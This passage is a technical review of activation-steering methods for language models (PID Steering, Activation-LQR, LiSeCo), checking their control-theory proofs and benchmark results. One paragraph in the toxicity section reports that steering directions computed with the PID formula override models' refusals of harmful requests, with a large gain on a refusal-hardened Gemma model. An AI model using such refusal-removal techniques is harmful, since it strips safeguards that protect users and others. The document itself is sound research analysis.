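Their own evidence that sequential estimation helps is weak. With Mean-AcT, it lowered Gemma's toxicity from 0.62% to 0.54%, a small change compared with the variation between runs, and Llama's from 1.40% to 1.38%. Nguyen and colleagues later found larger reductions with Mean-AcT, from 1.12% to 0.68% in Gemma and from 1.78% to 1.21% in Llama. With Linear-AcT in Gemma, they found that the toxicity rate measured by a classifier rose slightly, from 0.95% to 1.00%, while the rates measured by two judge models fell from 5.37% to 4.13% and from 5.92% to 4.64%.

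### PID Steering

Sequential estimation accounts for earlier steering, but the correction at each layer still depends only on the current gap. PID Steering, introduced by Nguyen and colleagues, also takes into account earlier gaps and how fast the gap is changing. It is named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard industrial controller.

The error at layer k is a difference in means:

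r(k) = average target state at layer k − average source state at layer k

In the sequential version, the source states are those of the undesired texts after steering at all earlier layers. The vector that the method adds at layer k is

u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

The researcher chooses the three gains Kp, Ki and Kd. The proportional term responds to the present error, and with Kp = 1 and the other gains at zero, the formula reduces to sequential Mean-AcT at full strength. The integral term adds up the errors of all earlier layers, so it can supply a correction even where the present error is zero. The derivative term responds to the change in the error since the previous layer. When the error is shrinking quickly, this change points opposite to the error and reduces the correction, which should prevent overshoot.

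u(k) can replace the usual difference in means in several steering methods. Nguyen and colleagues use the name PID-AcT for the combination of u(k) with Mean-AcT.

### Four layers by hand

A single number can stand in for the error vector. Suppose the error starts at 4, each layer passes on whatever error remains after steering, and each layer also adds a disturbance of 1:

r(k+1) = r(k) − u(k) + 1

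The proportional gain Kp is 0.5. The integral gain is 0.25 and the derivative gain is 0.5 in controllers that use them. The derivative term is zero at the first layer because no layer comes before it.

| Controller | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Leaving layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.125 |
| PI | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.125 |
| PID | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

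At layer 2, for example, the PID controller's earlier errors sum to 7 and the error has just fallen by 1. The correction is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.25, so the next error is 2 − 2.25 + 1 = 0.75.

With only the proportional term, the error settles at a steady-state error of 2, where the correction of 1 offsets the disturbance of 1. The PI controller brings the error to zero at layer 3 but then overshoots because of the past error it has accumulated.

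With these gains, the derivative term mostly delays the overshoot. The PID controller looks best after four layers, but if the network continued in the same way, its error would fall to −1.64 before recovering, almost as far as the PI controller's −1.69. Both errors would eventually settle at zero.

### Why earlier methods might leave an error

Nguyen and colleagues argue that activation addition, directional ablation and Mean-AcT are all proportional controllers and therefore share the flaw in the table's first row. They take pairs of contrasting prompts and approximate each layer by its linear response to small changes. The average error then follows the equation

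r(k+1) = A(k)·[r(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

Here the matrix A(k) describes the layer's average response, and w(k) is the disturbance. Part of the disturbance comes from differences between prompts. If the layer amplifies errors most for the prompts whose errors are largest, the average error grows more than the average response predicts. The rest comes from the layer's curvature, which the linear approximation leaves out.

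With u(k) = Kp·r(k), and with A and w constant, the error settles at

r = [I − (1 − Kp)·A]⁻¹·w

where I is the identity matrix. This is zero only if the disturbance is zero. Even at Kp = 1, which removes all of the error a layer receives, an error of w appears at the next one. Like Boyd's heater, a proportional controller needs some remaining error to produce any correction.

The argument fits sequential Mean-AcT, where r(k) is the gap that remains after earlier steering. It fits activation addition less well because that method computes its vector from an unsteered model and often adds it at only one layer, so the vector doesn't shrink as the gap closes. The error of activation addition may be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

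The propositions also assume that the disturbance is bounded, that the layers amplify by at most M, and that each gain is a single number that is the same in every direction and at every layer. For the proportional controller to be stable, Kp must lie within 1/M of 1. The stability range that Nguyen and colleagues give for Gemma-2-2B's integral gain implies an M of about 7.4, so Kp would have to be between about 0.86 and 1.14. Their experiments also include Kp = 0, well outside this range, so the theory doesn't cover all the settings they tried.

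### What the integral term can cancel

A correction at layer k affects the next layer's error only through layer k's response. The integral term can therefore cancel only the part of a disturbance that some change to the layer's input could have produced, which Nguyen and colleagues call the matched part. A disturbance along a direction in which the layer's output cannot vary is unmatched and remains no matter how the gains are set.

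Transformer layers copy their input to their output before adding to it, so few directions are likely to be strictly out of reach, though some may need very large corrections. The matched part also cancels exactly only if the disturbance and the layer's response stop changing. While they change from layer to layer, the accumulated sum is slightly out of date.

The proof that the PI controller is stable contains a sign error. Nguyen and colleagues write q for the largest fraction of an error that can remain after the proportional correction, and require q + M·Ki to be less than 1. Their proof depends on the matrix with rows (q, M·Ki) and (1, 1), whose determinant they calculate as q + M·Ki instead of q − M·Ki. The matrix actually has an eigenvalue above 1 for every positive Ki, so the proof does not establish stability.

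The condition guarantees stability in the simplest case, a single number with a constant positive response, but not in general. For example, if each layer multiplies the error by −0.5, with Kp = 0 and Ki = 0.5, the condition holds because 0.5 + 0.25 is less than 1, but the error eventually grows by about 15% per layer. The published range for Gemma's integral gain, −0.1355 to 0.1355, doesn't guarantee stability either, because it includes negative gains, which reinforce a persistent error.

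Real layers probably don't reverse the error in this way. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the error vectors of different layers pointed in broadly the same direction. The PI controller may well be stable along that direction, but the proof doesn't establish this. Their stability theorem for the full PID controller assumes a stable PI controller, so it has the same gap.

The theorem that the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot is also weaker than it sounds, because its proof compares the two controllers at one step as if their earlier errors had been identical. The derivative term changes those errors too, as the worked example shows.

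### What "steady state" can mean in a few dozen layers

In control theory, a steady state is the state a system reaches after running for a long time under constant conditions. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with its own weights, response A(k) and disturbance w(k). There is no reason for A(k) and w(k) to approach constant values before the last layer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the prediction by plotting how much of the average error still pointed in its initial direction at each layer. In their 150-layer random network, proportional control left this quantity above zero, PI control brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and PID control overshot less. But randomly initialized layers are statistically alike, so they come much closer to constant conditions than trained layers do. The plot also doesn't show errors that have turned in other directions.

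Part of the theory applies at any depth. For proportional control, the size of the error after k layers is at most

qᵏ × initial error + largest disturbance / (1 − q)

If q is 0.9, at most 6.5% of the initial error is left after 26 layers, but the disturbances may together contribute up to ten times the largest single disturbance. If q is 0.5, the initial error nearly disappears and the disturbances contribute at most twice the largest. A finite-depth version of "steady-state error" would therefore be the error left at the last steered layer. Nguyen and colleagues come close to this view when they note that they don't know at which layer the error will settle, and so want it to fall quickly.

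The integral term sums the difference in means over layers, but Skifstad and colleagues point out that the length of this difference can vary substantially between layers, because typical activation sizes do. The sum therefore gives more weight to layers with large activations, even if the gap there matters no more to the text than the gaps at other layers.

### Results on toxicity

Nguyen and colleagues followed the toxicity test of Rodríguez and colleagues, with 1,000 prompts and the RoBERTa-based classifier, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table compares PID-AcT with sequential Mean-AcT. The first perplexity column measures how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia text, and the second measures how well another model, Mistral-7B, predicts the steered model's output.

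| Model and method | Toxic (%) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, output | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 4.17 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Mean-AcT | 0.68 | 14.92 | 6.97 | 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PID-AcT | 0.51 | 15.22 | 7.02 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, unsteered | 5.80 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.21 | 9.83 | 5.71 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, PID-AcT | 0.72 | 9.56 | 6.08 | 64.5 |

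Both methods remove most of the toxic output. In Gemma, they differ by less than two texts per thousand, which is about as large as the variation between runs. The original Mean-AcT result for Gemma, 0.54%, is also almost the same as PID-AcT's 0.51%. The Llama result is better evidence for the extra terms, with a difference of five texts per thousand and no further loss in MMLU score.

In Gemma, PID-AcT had the highest Wikipedia perplexity and the lowest MMLU score of the methods compared. The integral term may therefore work partly by strengthening the total intervention. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the gains, toxicity in Gemma fell sharply as the integral gain Ki rose from 0 to 0.05, then leveled off. This shows that the integral term has an effect, but not that the effect comes from removing a steady-state error.

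They also used the PID formula to compute directions that override a model's refusal of harmful requests. On seven of the eight models, this raised the success rate by 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points over the plain difference in means. On the eighth, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to keep refusing beyond the first few words, the success rate rose from 11.9% to 34.8%.

### Feedback only during calibration

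Nguyen and colleagues describe PID Steering as closed loop, whereas Skifstad and colleagues count it as open loop because of its offline calculations. Each description is accurate for a different stage of the method.

Calibration involves feedback, since the error at each layer reflects the steering at earlier ones. It produces one vector per layer. When the model then answers a user, it adds these same vectors whatever the prompt or its current hidden state, so there is no feedback at that stage.

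The integral term can therefore offset a disturbance that affected the calibration texts on average, but the stored vectors can't adjust to a disturbance created by an unusual prompt. Any guarantee about r(k) applies only to the average over the calibration texts, so activations on a single prompt can be far from the target even if that average error is zero.

Linear-AcT is a partial exception because its correction depends on the current activation. It multiplies the activation's distance from the toxic average by ω and adds the result to the target average, so it doesn't bring every activation to one value. If ω is 0.5, a value that starts 2 above the toxic average ends 1 above the target average.

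### The retest

Skifstad and colleagues compared these methods with their own on six models. They generated up to 100 tokens per prompt and tuned every method for low toxicity and varied wording. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with the output's perplexity in parentheses.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 (8.9) | 0.18 (31.9) | 1.50 (12.7) | 3.10 (10.1) |
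| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 0.50 (8.7) | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.92 (8.8) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 (9.0) | 0.04 (23.0) | 0.34 (12.7) | 0.62 (10.0) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.72 (7.9) | 0.70 (7.6) | 1.04 (7.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 (8.3) | 0.78 (8.0) | 0.96 (7.9) | 1.20 (8.1) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 3.64 (10.0) | 3.52 (9.0) | 0.78 (8.9) |

PID-AcT's advantage over Mean-AcT does not reappear. It has lower toxicity in only two models, by 0.02 and 0.12 points, well within the variation between runs. Mean-AcT's very low toxicity scores in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B are not clear wins either, because it raised those models' perplexity to between two and four times the unsteered value.

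In Qwen-2.5-14B, neither Mean-AcT nor PID-AcT reduced toxicity. Both raised perplexity, so the steering wasn't simply too weak to affect the model. Linear-AcT did reduce toxicity in this model, so the example texts evidently contained usable information. Skifstad and colleagues don't explain the failure. Possible causes include a difference in spread between the toxic and non-toxic activations and a poor choice of settings.

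The retest also has weaknesses. Skifstad and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and their tables show signs of copying errors. On TruthfulQA, for example, PID-AcT has the same three scores and margins of error for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The Qwen-2.5-14B result therefore needs independent replication before it is taken to show that the retested method fails in general.

They also tested a PID controller that measures feature strength during the run, which reduced toxicity in Qwen-2.5-14B to 0.60%. It differs from PID-AcT in both its setpoint and its use of feedback, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference in results.

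## Setting a feature strength for every layer

Skifstad and colleagues set a target for each individual hidden state instead of matching a dataset's average. At every layer, their method measures the feature strength of the newest token's hidden state, compares it with that layer's target, called the linear feature setpoint, and corrects for the difference. They named the controller Activation-LQR after the linear quadratic regulator, a control engineering method from 1960. The user chooses one number, λ, and the method turns it into a setpoint for each layer.

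### From λ to a setpoint

In the toxicity experiments, the positive examples are prompts with a toxicity score of at most 0.1, and the negative examples are prompts with a score of at least 0.8. At each layer k, the difference in means between the two sets has length μ_k and direction v_k, and a hidden state z_k has the feature strength β_k = v_k·z_k. Because v_k points from the toxic average to the benign one, a higher strength should mean less toxic text. The setpoint is

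β*_k = λμ_k

λ is measured in units of the gap between the two averages at each layer. A single setpoint for all layers would work poorly because typical activation sizes differ between layers. Suppose the gap is 2 at layer 5 and 20 at layer 20. A setpoint of 10 would equal five gaps at layer 5 but only half a gap at layer 20. Setting λ = 1.5 instead gives setpoints of 3 and 30, each 1.5 times the gap at its layer.

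The error is β*_k − β_k, and adding (β*_k − β_k)v_k to the hidden state removes it. The proof that no shorter shift would do so takes only a few lines. A shift x reaches the setpoint only if v_k·x = β*_k − β_k. Every such shift has the form

x = (β*_k − β_k)v_k + w

where w is at right angles to v_k. By Pythagoras, the squared length of x is (β*_k − β_k)² + |w|², which is smallest when w = 0. The shift along v_k is therefore the unique shortest one. It is not necessarily the least harmful one, since other features' directions can overlap with v_k.

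### Where λ = 1 lies

Unlike in Activation Transport, λ = 1 generally doesn't bring a hidden state to the average of the positive examples. Suppose the positive average has a feature strength of 12 and the negative average has a strength of 8. The gap μ is 4, so λ = 1 sets a target of 4, which is below both averages. A hidden state at 10 would then move down to 4, away from the positive average. Matching the positive average in this example takes λ = 3.

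This happens because the setpoint is measured in gaps from zero, and a feature strength of zero has no special meaning. The λ that matches the positive average is that average's strength divided by the gap μ. This λ equals 1 only if the negative average has a strength of zero, and it can differ between layers. If the averages at another layer have strengths of 5 and −5, the gap is 10 and λ = 0.5 matches the positive average. Setting λ = 1 for the whole model would therefore overshoot the positive average at this layer and fall below the negative average at the other.

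Counting from the negative average would solve the problem:

β*_k = (strength of the negative average) + λμ_k

With this definition, λ = 0 means the negative average and λ = 1 means the positive average at every layer. The definition needs no new measurements, because the method already calculates both averages.

The original definition caused no obvious trouble in practice. When Skifstad and colleagues varied λ in six models, toxicity had fallen sharply by λ = 0.5 in all of them. If the averages had usually been arranged as in the first example, a setpoint that low should have made the text more toxic. The toxic averages therefore probably have strengths near or below zero in the layers that matter most. This evidence is indirect, because a large enough disturbance to the model might also reduce toxicity.

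### Planning corrections across layers

Later layers transform whatever a controller adds, so a correction may shrink, grow or change direction. Instead of adding the shortest shift at every layer, the linear quadratic regulator uses these later effects to calculate how much to correct at each one.

Lall, in *Linear quadratic regulator*, a Stanford lecture, introduces the method as a compromise between two aims: keeping the state close to its target and keeping the corrections small. These aims conflict, since the quickest way to remove a deviation is a large correction. The regulator therefore minimizes a total cost with a penalty for each. In the simplest case, each layer contributes

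q × (deviation from the target)² + r × (size of the correction)²

and a further penalty applies to the deviation after the last layer. Only the ratio of the weights matters. A higher q makes the controller correct more strongly, and a higher r makes it more sparing. Because the penalties are squares, one correction of 4 costs as much as sixteen corrections of 1, which favors spreading the work over many layers. In the general case, matrices Q and R replace q and r, so different directions can have different weights.

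To predict how a deviation will change, the regulator needs each layer's Jacobian, A_k. This is a matrix that lists how much each number in the layer's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 17 million entries. Skifstad and colleagues calculate it at the average hidden state of the positive examples. Near that state,

deviation after layer k ≈ A_k × (deviation before layer k) + correction

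The regulator then works backward from the last layer. Lall illustrates the idea with the cheapest route from San Francisco to New York. Starting from New York, the method finds the lowest remaining fare from each city by adding the price of each outgoing flight to the lowest remaining fare from its destination, then taking the smallest total. This avoids searching every complete route. In a language model, layers take the place of cities, and a penalty for all later deviations and corrections takes the place of the remaining fare.

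A matrix S_k records this remaining cost for any deviation that enters layer k. At the end, S equals the final penalty matrix. Working backward, each layer's gain matrix K_k and remaining cost follow from those of the next:

K_k = (S_{k+1} + R)⁻¹·S_{k+1}·A_k

S_k = Q + A_kᵀ·S_{k+1}·(A_k − K_k)

A one-dimensional example with two layers shows the effect of planning ahead. Suppose all penalties are 1 and the first layer passes deviations on unchanged. If the second layer halves deviations, the controller's gain there is 0.25, and the total cost from that layer's input onward is 1.125 times the squared deviation. The gain at the first layer is then 1.125/2.125, or about 0.53. If the second layer doubles deviations instead, that cost is 3 times the squared deviation and the first layer's gain rises to 0.75. The controller corrects more at the first layer because the second would amplify any remaining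 error. PID controllers can't make this adjustment because they use only present and past errors.

### The control law

The standard regulator multiplies the gain matrix by the hidden state's whole deviation from a reference. Activation-LQR uses only the deviation in feature strength, which gives the law

u_k = (β*_k − v_k·z_k)·K_k v_k

At layer k, the method measures the feature's strength as the dot product v_k·z_k. It subtracts this from the setpoint, multiplies the error by the vector K_k v_k and adds the result to the layer's output. If the setpoint is 5, the measured strength is 2 and K_k v_k is (0.2, 0.5), the error is 3 and the method adds (0.6, 1.5). It repeats this at each layer for every new token. The method is closed loop because the size of the correction depends on the current hidden state, although the gains stay fixed.

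The correction usually points in a different direction from v_k, because the method measures the error before the layer and adds the correction after it. If there were no penalty on corrections, K_k would equal A_k, and the correction would have approximately the same effect as moving the hidden state exactly to its setpoint before the layer. With any penalty, the controller corrects less than this, so Activation-LQR leaves some error by design.

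Activation-LQR can also miss a setpoint because the setpoints change from layer to layer. Suppose λ is 1.5 and the gap grows from 4 to 6 between one layer and the next, so the setpoint rises from 6 to 9. If a hidden state has a strength of exactly 6, the controller adds nothing. If the layer then raises the strength only to 7, the error at the next layer is 2. Activation-LQR has no integral term to build up a correction when such errors recur.

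The regulator is optimal for a linear system that follows a fixed reference. It may not be optimal here, because the target is always the nearest state with the right feature strength, so it moves with the hidden state. The penalty in the toxicity sweeps also appears to weight deviations equally in all directions. Lall gives a standard form of the penalty matrix Q that penalizes only a chosen output of the system. With feature strength as that output, Q would be a multiple of v_k v_kᵀ, and the regulator would plan directly for the quantity that has a setpoint.

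Skifstad and colleagues list the memory needed for the gain matrices as a limitation of the method. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the matrices take up about 2 GB in addition to the model's 9.6 GB. But K_k and v_k are both fixed before the run, so a user who steers along one fixed direction could store only their product for each layer. These vectors would take up less than a megabyte in total.

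The method also slows generation, from 47 to 34 tokens per second in Llama-3-8B. The matrices are probably not the main cause, because Setpoint-PID, a simpler controller that Skifstad and colleagues built for comparison, runs at almost the same speed without them. Setpoint-PID measures the same error during the run and tracks the same setpoints, but uses a PID formula instead of a model of the layers. Comparing the method with Setpoint-PID is therefore a better test of planning than comparing it with PID-AcT, which calculates its corrections in advance.

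### Why the gains can be reused

Recalculating Jacobians for every token would take too much time and memory, so Skifstad and colleagues calculate the gains once and use them for all prompts. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar across prompts.

To test this, they calculated 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared every pair. A Jacobian can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, each with a factor by which the layer amplifies a change. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the output directions of the few pairs that dominate, weighted by amplification. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about clouds, it was more consistent, at around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models showed a similar pattern. Jacobians from computer code were also somewhat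 similar to those from Japanese text or adversarial prompts, but less so than Jacobians from the same group were to each other.

The score leaves out the input directions, which matter for control. Two layers that send their strongest outputs in the same direction would score 1 even if they respond to entirely different inputs, so a shift along v_k might have a large effect in one and none in the other. Since the law depends on A_k v_k, comparing that vector across prompts would be a more direct test. One reason to expect some similarity is that each layer adds to a copy of its input, so part of the Jacobian is the same for every prompt.

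Other claims about linearity don't establish the same thing. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* shows that a linear system can almost exactly reproduce a model's computation on one input, but another input may need a different system. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) uses a linear model with only 32 dimensions to approximate how GPT-2's layers pass on interventions, and the approximation is more accurate for larger language models. This supports planning across layers, but only near a given context.

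A Jacobian also describes small changes, whereas steering may require large ones. The LessWrong essay *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* derives a radius within which the response to steering stays approximately linear and finds that it is smaller than much steering work assumes. At one setting, the linearity test failed on 92% of inputs in the median case. This failure could occur even if Jacobians were similar across prompts, because every prompt's response could curve in the same way.

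### What the error bounds require

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the hidden state can be from a reference trajectory, which is one chosen hidden state for each layer. Their method section uses the averages of the positive examples as this reference. The bound on the deviation at layer k adds up what remains of the initial deviation and the errors from each earlier layer i:

remaining initial deviation + Σ (amplification from i to k) × (ε_i + ½·L_i × deviation_i²)

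Here ε_i is the correction that would make the reference a possible run of the model. It is usually nonzero, because passing an average hidden state through a nonlinear layer doesn't give exactly the next layer's average. L_i measures the layer's curvature. If the controlled layers shrink deviations quickly enough, errors from early layers have little effect later.

Corollary 4.3 turns this into a bound on the error in feature strength. That error has two parts:

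v_k·z_k − β*_k = v_k·(z_k − reference) + (v_k·reference − β*_k)

The proof drops the second part by assuming that the reference itself has a strength of β*_k. The bound depends on this assumption, which the positive average generally doesn't satisfy. In the example with averages at 12 and 8, λ = 1 gives a setpoint of 4. A hidden state that followed the reference perfectly would miss the setpoint by 8, even though the published bound could be close to zero.

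The gap is easy to fix, either by adding the distance between the reference's strength and the setpoint to the bound, or by shifting the reference along v_k until its strength is β*_k. The shift changes ε_i and may make it larger.

A second mismatch, which is harder to fix, is that the theorem describes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference, while Activation-LQR corrects only the part along v_k. Suppose a layer multiplies deviations by 1.2 in every direction and the gain is 0.8. The theorem's controller reduces that factor to 0.4 in every direction, but Activation-LQR reduces it only along v_k. After ten such layers, deviations in the other directions would be about six times as large with Activation-LQR, but would almost vanish with the theorem's controller. Real layers mix directions, so these deviations can later affect the feature strength.

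The bound's constants also come from samples. To estimate L_i, Skifstad and colleagues ran the model on random prompts, calculated the curvature implied by each run and took the largest value. An unusual prompt could produce a larger value, so the theory identifies the sources of error but doesn't guarantee a limit on the error for a new prompt. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviations stayed within the bound. Tracking also remained stable on Japanese and adversarial prompts, although the bound became looser. In these tests, the controller followed a whole reference trajectory, so they don't show how close Activation-LQR brings the feature strength to λμ_k.

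### Toxicity

The main test used 1,000 prompts in each of five runs. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with the perplexity of the output in parentheses.

| Model | Unsteered | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 (8.9) | 0.04 (192.0) | 0.04 (11.9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 0.80 (11.7) | 0.18 (12.3) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 (9.0) | 0.66 (375.9) | 0.12 (22.4) |
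| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.66 (8.1) | 0.12 (8.4) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 (8.3) | 0.20 (8.8) | 0.14 (9.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 0.60 (8.2) | 0.12 (9.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 (8.6) | 0.28 (8.9) | 0.22 (8.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 (7.7) | 2.32 (6.7) | 1.12 (7.9) |

In Gemma-2-2B, these percentages correspond to 208 toxic texts out of 5,000 without steering, 40 with Setpoint-PID and 9 with Activation-LQR. But Activation-LQR raised perplexity by 37%, to the highest level of any method tested on that model. Mean-AcT left more toxic text but did not raise perplexity. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, Activation-LQR gave similar reductions with smaller increases in perplexity. MMLU scores in these three models changed by about one point or less.

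Skifstad and colleagues describe the reduction in toxicity as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold. Their percentages work out to 17-fold to 43-fold for the four models in their main comparison, and only 5-fold for Llama-3.1-70B. Activation-LQR still had the lowest toxicity, or tied for it, in every model except Qwen-2.5-3B, where Mean-AcT did slightly better at a similarly high perplexity.

With perplexities of 192 and 376, Setpoint-PID's output in the two small models was probably close to nonsense. The tuning may have contributed to this as much as the controller did. Skifstad and colleagues treated perplexity as a blind check rather than a tuning target, although a table caption mentions keeping it within an acceptable margin. They tuned for high Dist scores, which don't rule out nonsense because random text rarely repeats itself. In Qwen-2.5-3B, Setpoint-PID's Dist-2 score, the share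 of distinct word pairs, rose from 0.67 to 0.84 as the text deteriorated.

A separate experiment compared the two controllers at the same values of λ, using only highly toxic prompts. Without steering, 43.7% of Llama-3.2-1B's continuations were toxic, and the Dist-2 score was 0.66. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations after steering, with Dist-2 in parentheses.

| λ | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
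|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.7 (0.64) | 19.6 (0.55) |
| 1 | 7.0 (0.60) | 13.4 (0.56) |
| 1.5 | 1.0 (0.40) | 6.9 (0.54) |
| 2 | 0.3 (0.13) | 2.8 (0.53) |
| 2.5 | not reported | 0.8 (0.48) |

At λ = 1.5, Activation-LQR left almost seven times as much toxic text as the other controller, although the same λ should have produced roughly the same toxicity if both had reached their setpoints. Activation-LQR most likely stops short of its setpoint because it penalizes corrections. In other sweeps, raising Q lowered toxicity at every λ and eventually made the text incoherent. The effect of λ therefore depends on the penalties, which makes λ partly a setpoint and partly a strength coefficient.

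It is fairer to compare how varied the text is at equal toxicity. Setpoint-PID's text was more varied at about 7% toxicity, with a Dist-2 score of 0.60 against 0.54 for Activation-LQR, but Activation-LQR's was more varied at about 1%, with 0.48 against 0.40. This fits Skifstad and colleagues' suggestion that planning helps mainly when the target is extreme. However, the value of planning appears to depend on the model, since the results for Gemma-2-2B don't fit this pattern. On that model, Setpoint-PID reached 0.4% toxicity with a Dist-2 score of 0.58, while Activation-LQR got no lower than 1.0%, with a score of 0.56.

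The directions also reduced toxicity on a different collection of toxic comments, from Jigsaw. Toxicity fell from 7.18% to 0.24% in Llama-3-8B and from 3.44% to zero in Gemma-2-9B.

### Truthfulness

The gains on TruthfulQA were large, but the biggest models also lost general knowledge. The scores below are the product of truthfulness and informativeness. Each group of three numbers shows the results without steering, with Setpoint-PID and with Activation-LQR.

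| Model | TruthfulQA product (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2, 58.1, 58.0 | 29.6, 31.3, 29.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6, 58.3, 67.8 | 51.9, 50.8, 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.6, 52.1, 60.6 | 67.8, 63.6, 65.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2, 63.0, 63.6 | 64.7, 64.4, 65.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5, 60.2, 63.8 | 71.7, 70.1, 70.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2, 61.5, 76.3 | 78.8, 75.9, 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3, 78.5, 84.7 | 82.8, 79.2, 75.4 |

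Activation-LQR raised the TruthfulQA product of truthfulness and informativeness by 23 points in Qwen-2.5-14B and 29 points in Qwen-2.5-32B, while MMLU scores fell by about 7 points in both. Informativeness stayed above 94%, so the steered models were not simply refusing to answer. But becoming more truthful should not make a model worse at exam questions, so some of the gain may come from a cautious or corrective style of answer that suits TruthfulQA.

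Steering can make a model more truthful without a loss this large. ODESteer, a competing method based on differential equations, raised the product in Qwen-2.5-14B to 71.6% and left MMLU at 78.1%. Users who need the model's general knowledge might prefer that result to Activation-LQR's extra five points.

The absolute scores may also be too high for every method. Skifstad and colleagues took their examples from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version and tested the models on its open-ended version, which contains the same questions. Unless they held some questions out, the steering directions come partly from the correct answers to the test. The original Inference-Time Intervention experiments kept separate questions for testing. The overlap affects the ranking less than the scores, because the other methods used the same examples.

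### Requesting a concept

Skifstad and colleagues also used λ to make stories mention a chosen concept. They prompted models 500 times with "Once upon a time", and Llama-3.1-8B judged whether each continuation was relevant to the concept. Prevalence is the percentage judged relevant. In one experiment, they steered towards football and church at once. Each concept had its own feature direction and error, but both shared the same λ.

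| λ | Football (%) | Church (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | 61 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 81 | 27 |
| 2 | 88 | 47 |
| 2.5 | 90 | 62 |

Both concepts appeared in more stories as λ increased, but at very different rates. At λ = 1, football was more than three times as common as church. Football gained 47 percentage points between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 but only 2 between λ = 2 and λ = 2.5, while church was still rising quickly over that last interval. A user who wants a concept to appear in half the stories would therefore have to measure its prevalence at different values of λ to find the right one.

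Prevalence is also a poor measure of how well the concept fits the story. One story steered towards dogs introduced a puppy named Poodle and soon became a description of dogs' coats. Similarly, when the feature was refusal, removing refusals did not always produce the behavior that the direction was meant to represent.

### Setpoints for video

Video models need a smaller representation before this kind of control is practical. In one example from *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the hidden state contains almost 88 million numbers, so a full Jacobian would take up more than 30 petabytes. The paper instead projects the hidden state onto a 64-dimensional space derived from pairs of prompts with and without the feature. The feature direction, the gap between averages, and the setpoint (again λ times the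 gap) are all defined in this smaller space.

The projection adds more error because the controller can't measure any part of the feature outside the smaller space. Hong and colleagues include this part in their bound. They also state explicitly that the reference must have the setpoint's strength, the condition that appears only in the proof for language models.

Steering reduced the Wan2.1 model's average violation rate from 36.9% to 14.6% on a benchmark of prompts designed to produce unsafe videos. The best alternative reduced it to 26.1%. On another benchmark, steering reduced HunyuanVideo-1.5's rate from 31.5% to 12.2%. The steered videos usually resembled the originals less than videos from competing methods did. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the removal of harmful content, which can require large changes to a scene. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic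 Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) applies a similar reduced version of the regulator to models that produce actions.

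## Keeping a probe's reading inside an allowed range

Activation-LQR pulls every hidden state towards one feature strength, even a state that is already less toxic than its setpoint. Someone who only wants to avoid toxic text needs a limit instead. LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) lets the user set a range of acceptable scores and corrects a hidden state only if its score falls outside that range. The score is the probability that a probe assigns to a property such as toxicity, so a user might ask for a toxicity score of at most 0.1. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) introduced the method with an upper limit on toxicity. Cheng and Amo Alonso later extended it to ranges with lower and upper limits, and to sentiment and output language.

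### From scored texts to a region

LiSeCo needs a probe for every layer it steers. Cheng and colleagues ran scored or labelled texts through each model, recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer, and trained a linear probe on each layer's states. The probe has a weight vector W, and it turns a hidden state x into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−W·x))

The score is 0.5 when W·x is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2. W·x is the logarithm of the odds, so a limit α on the score corresponds to a limit L on W·x:

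L = log(α / (1 − α))

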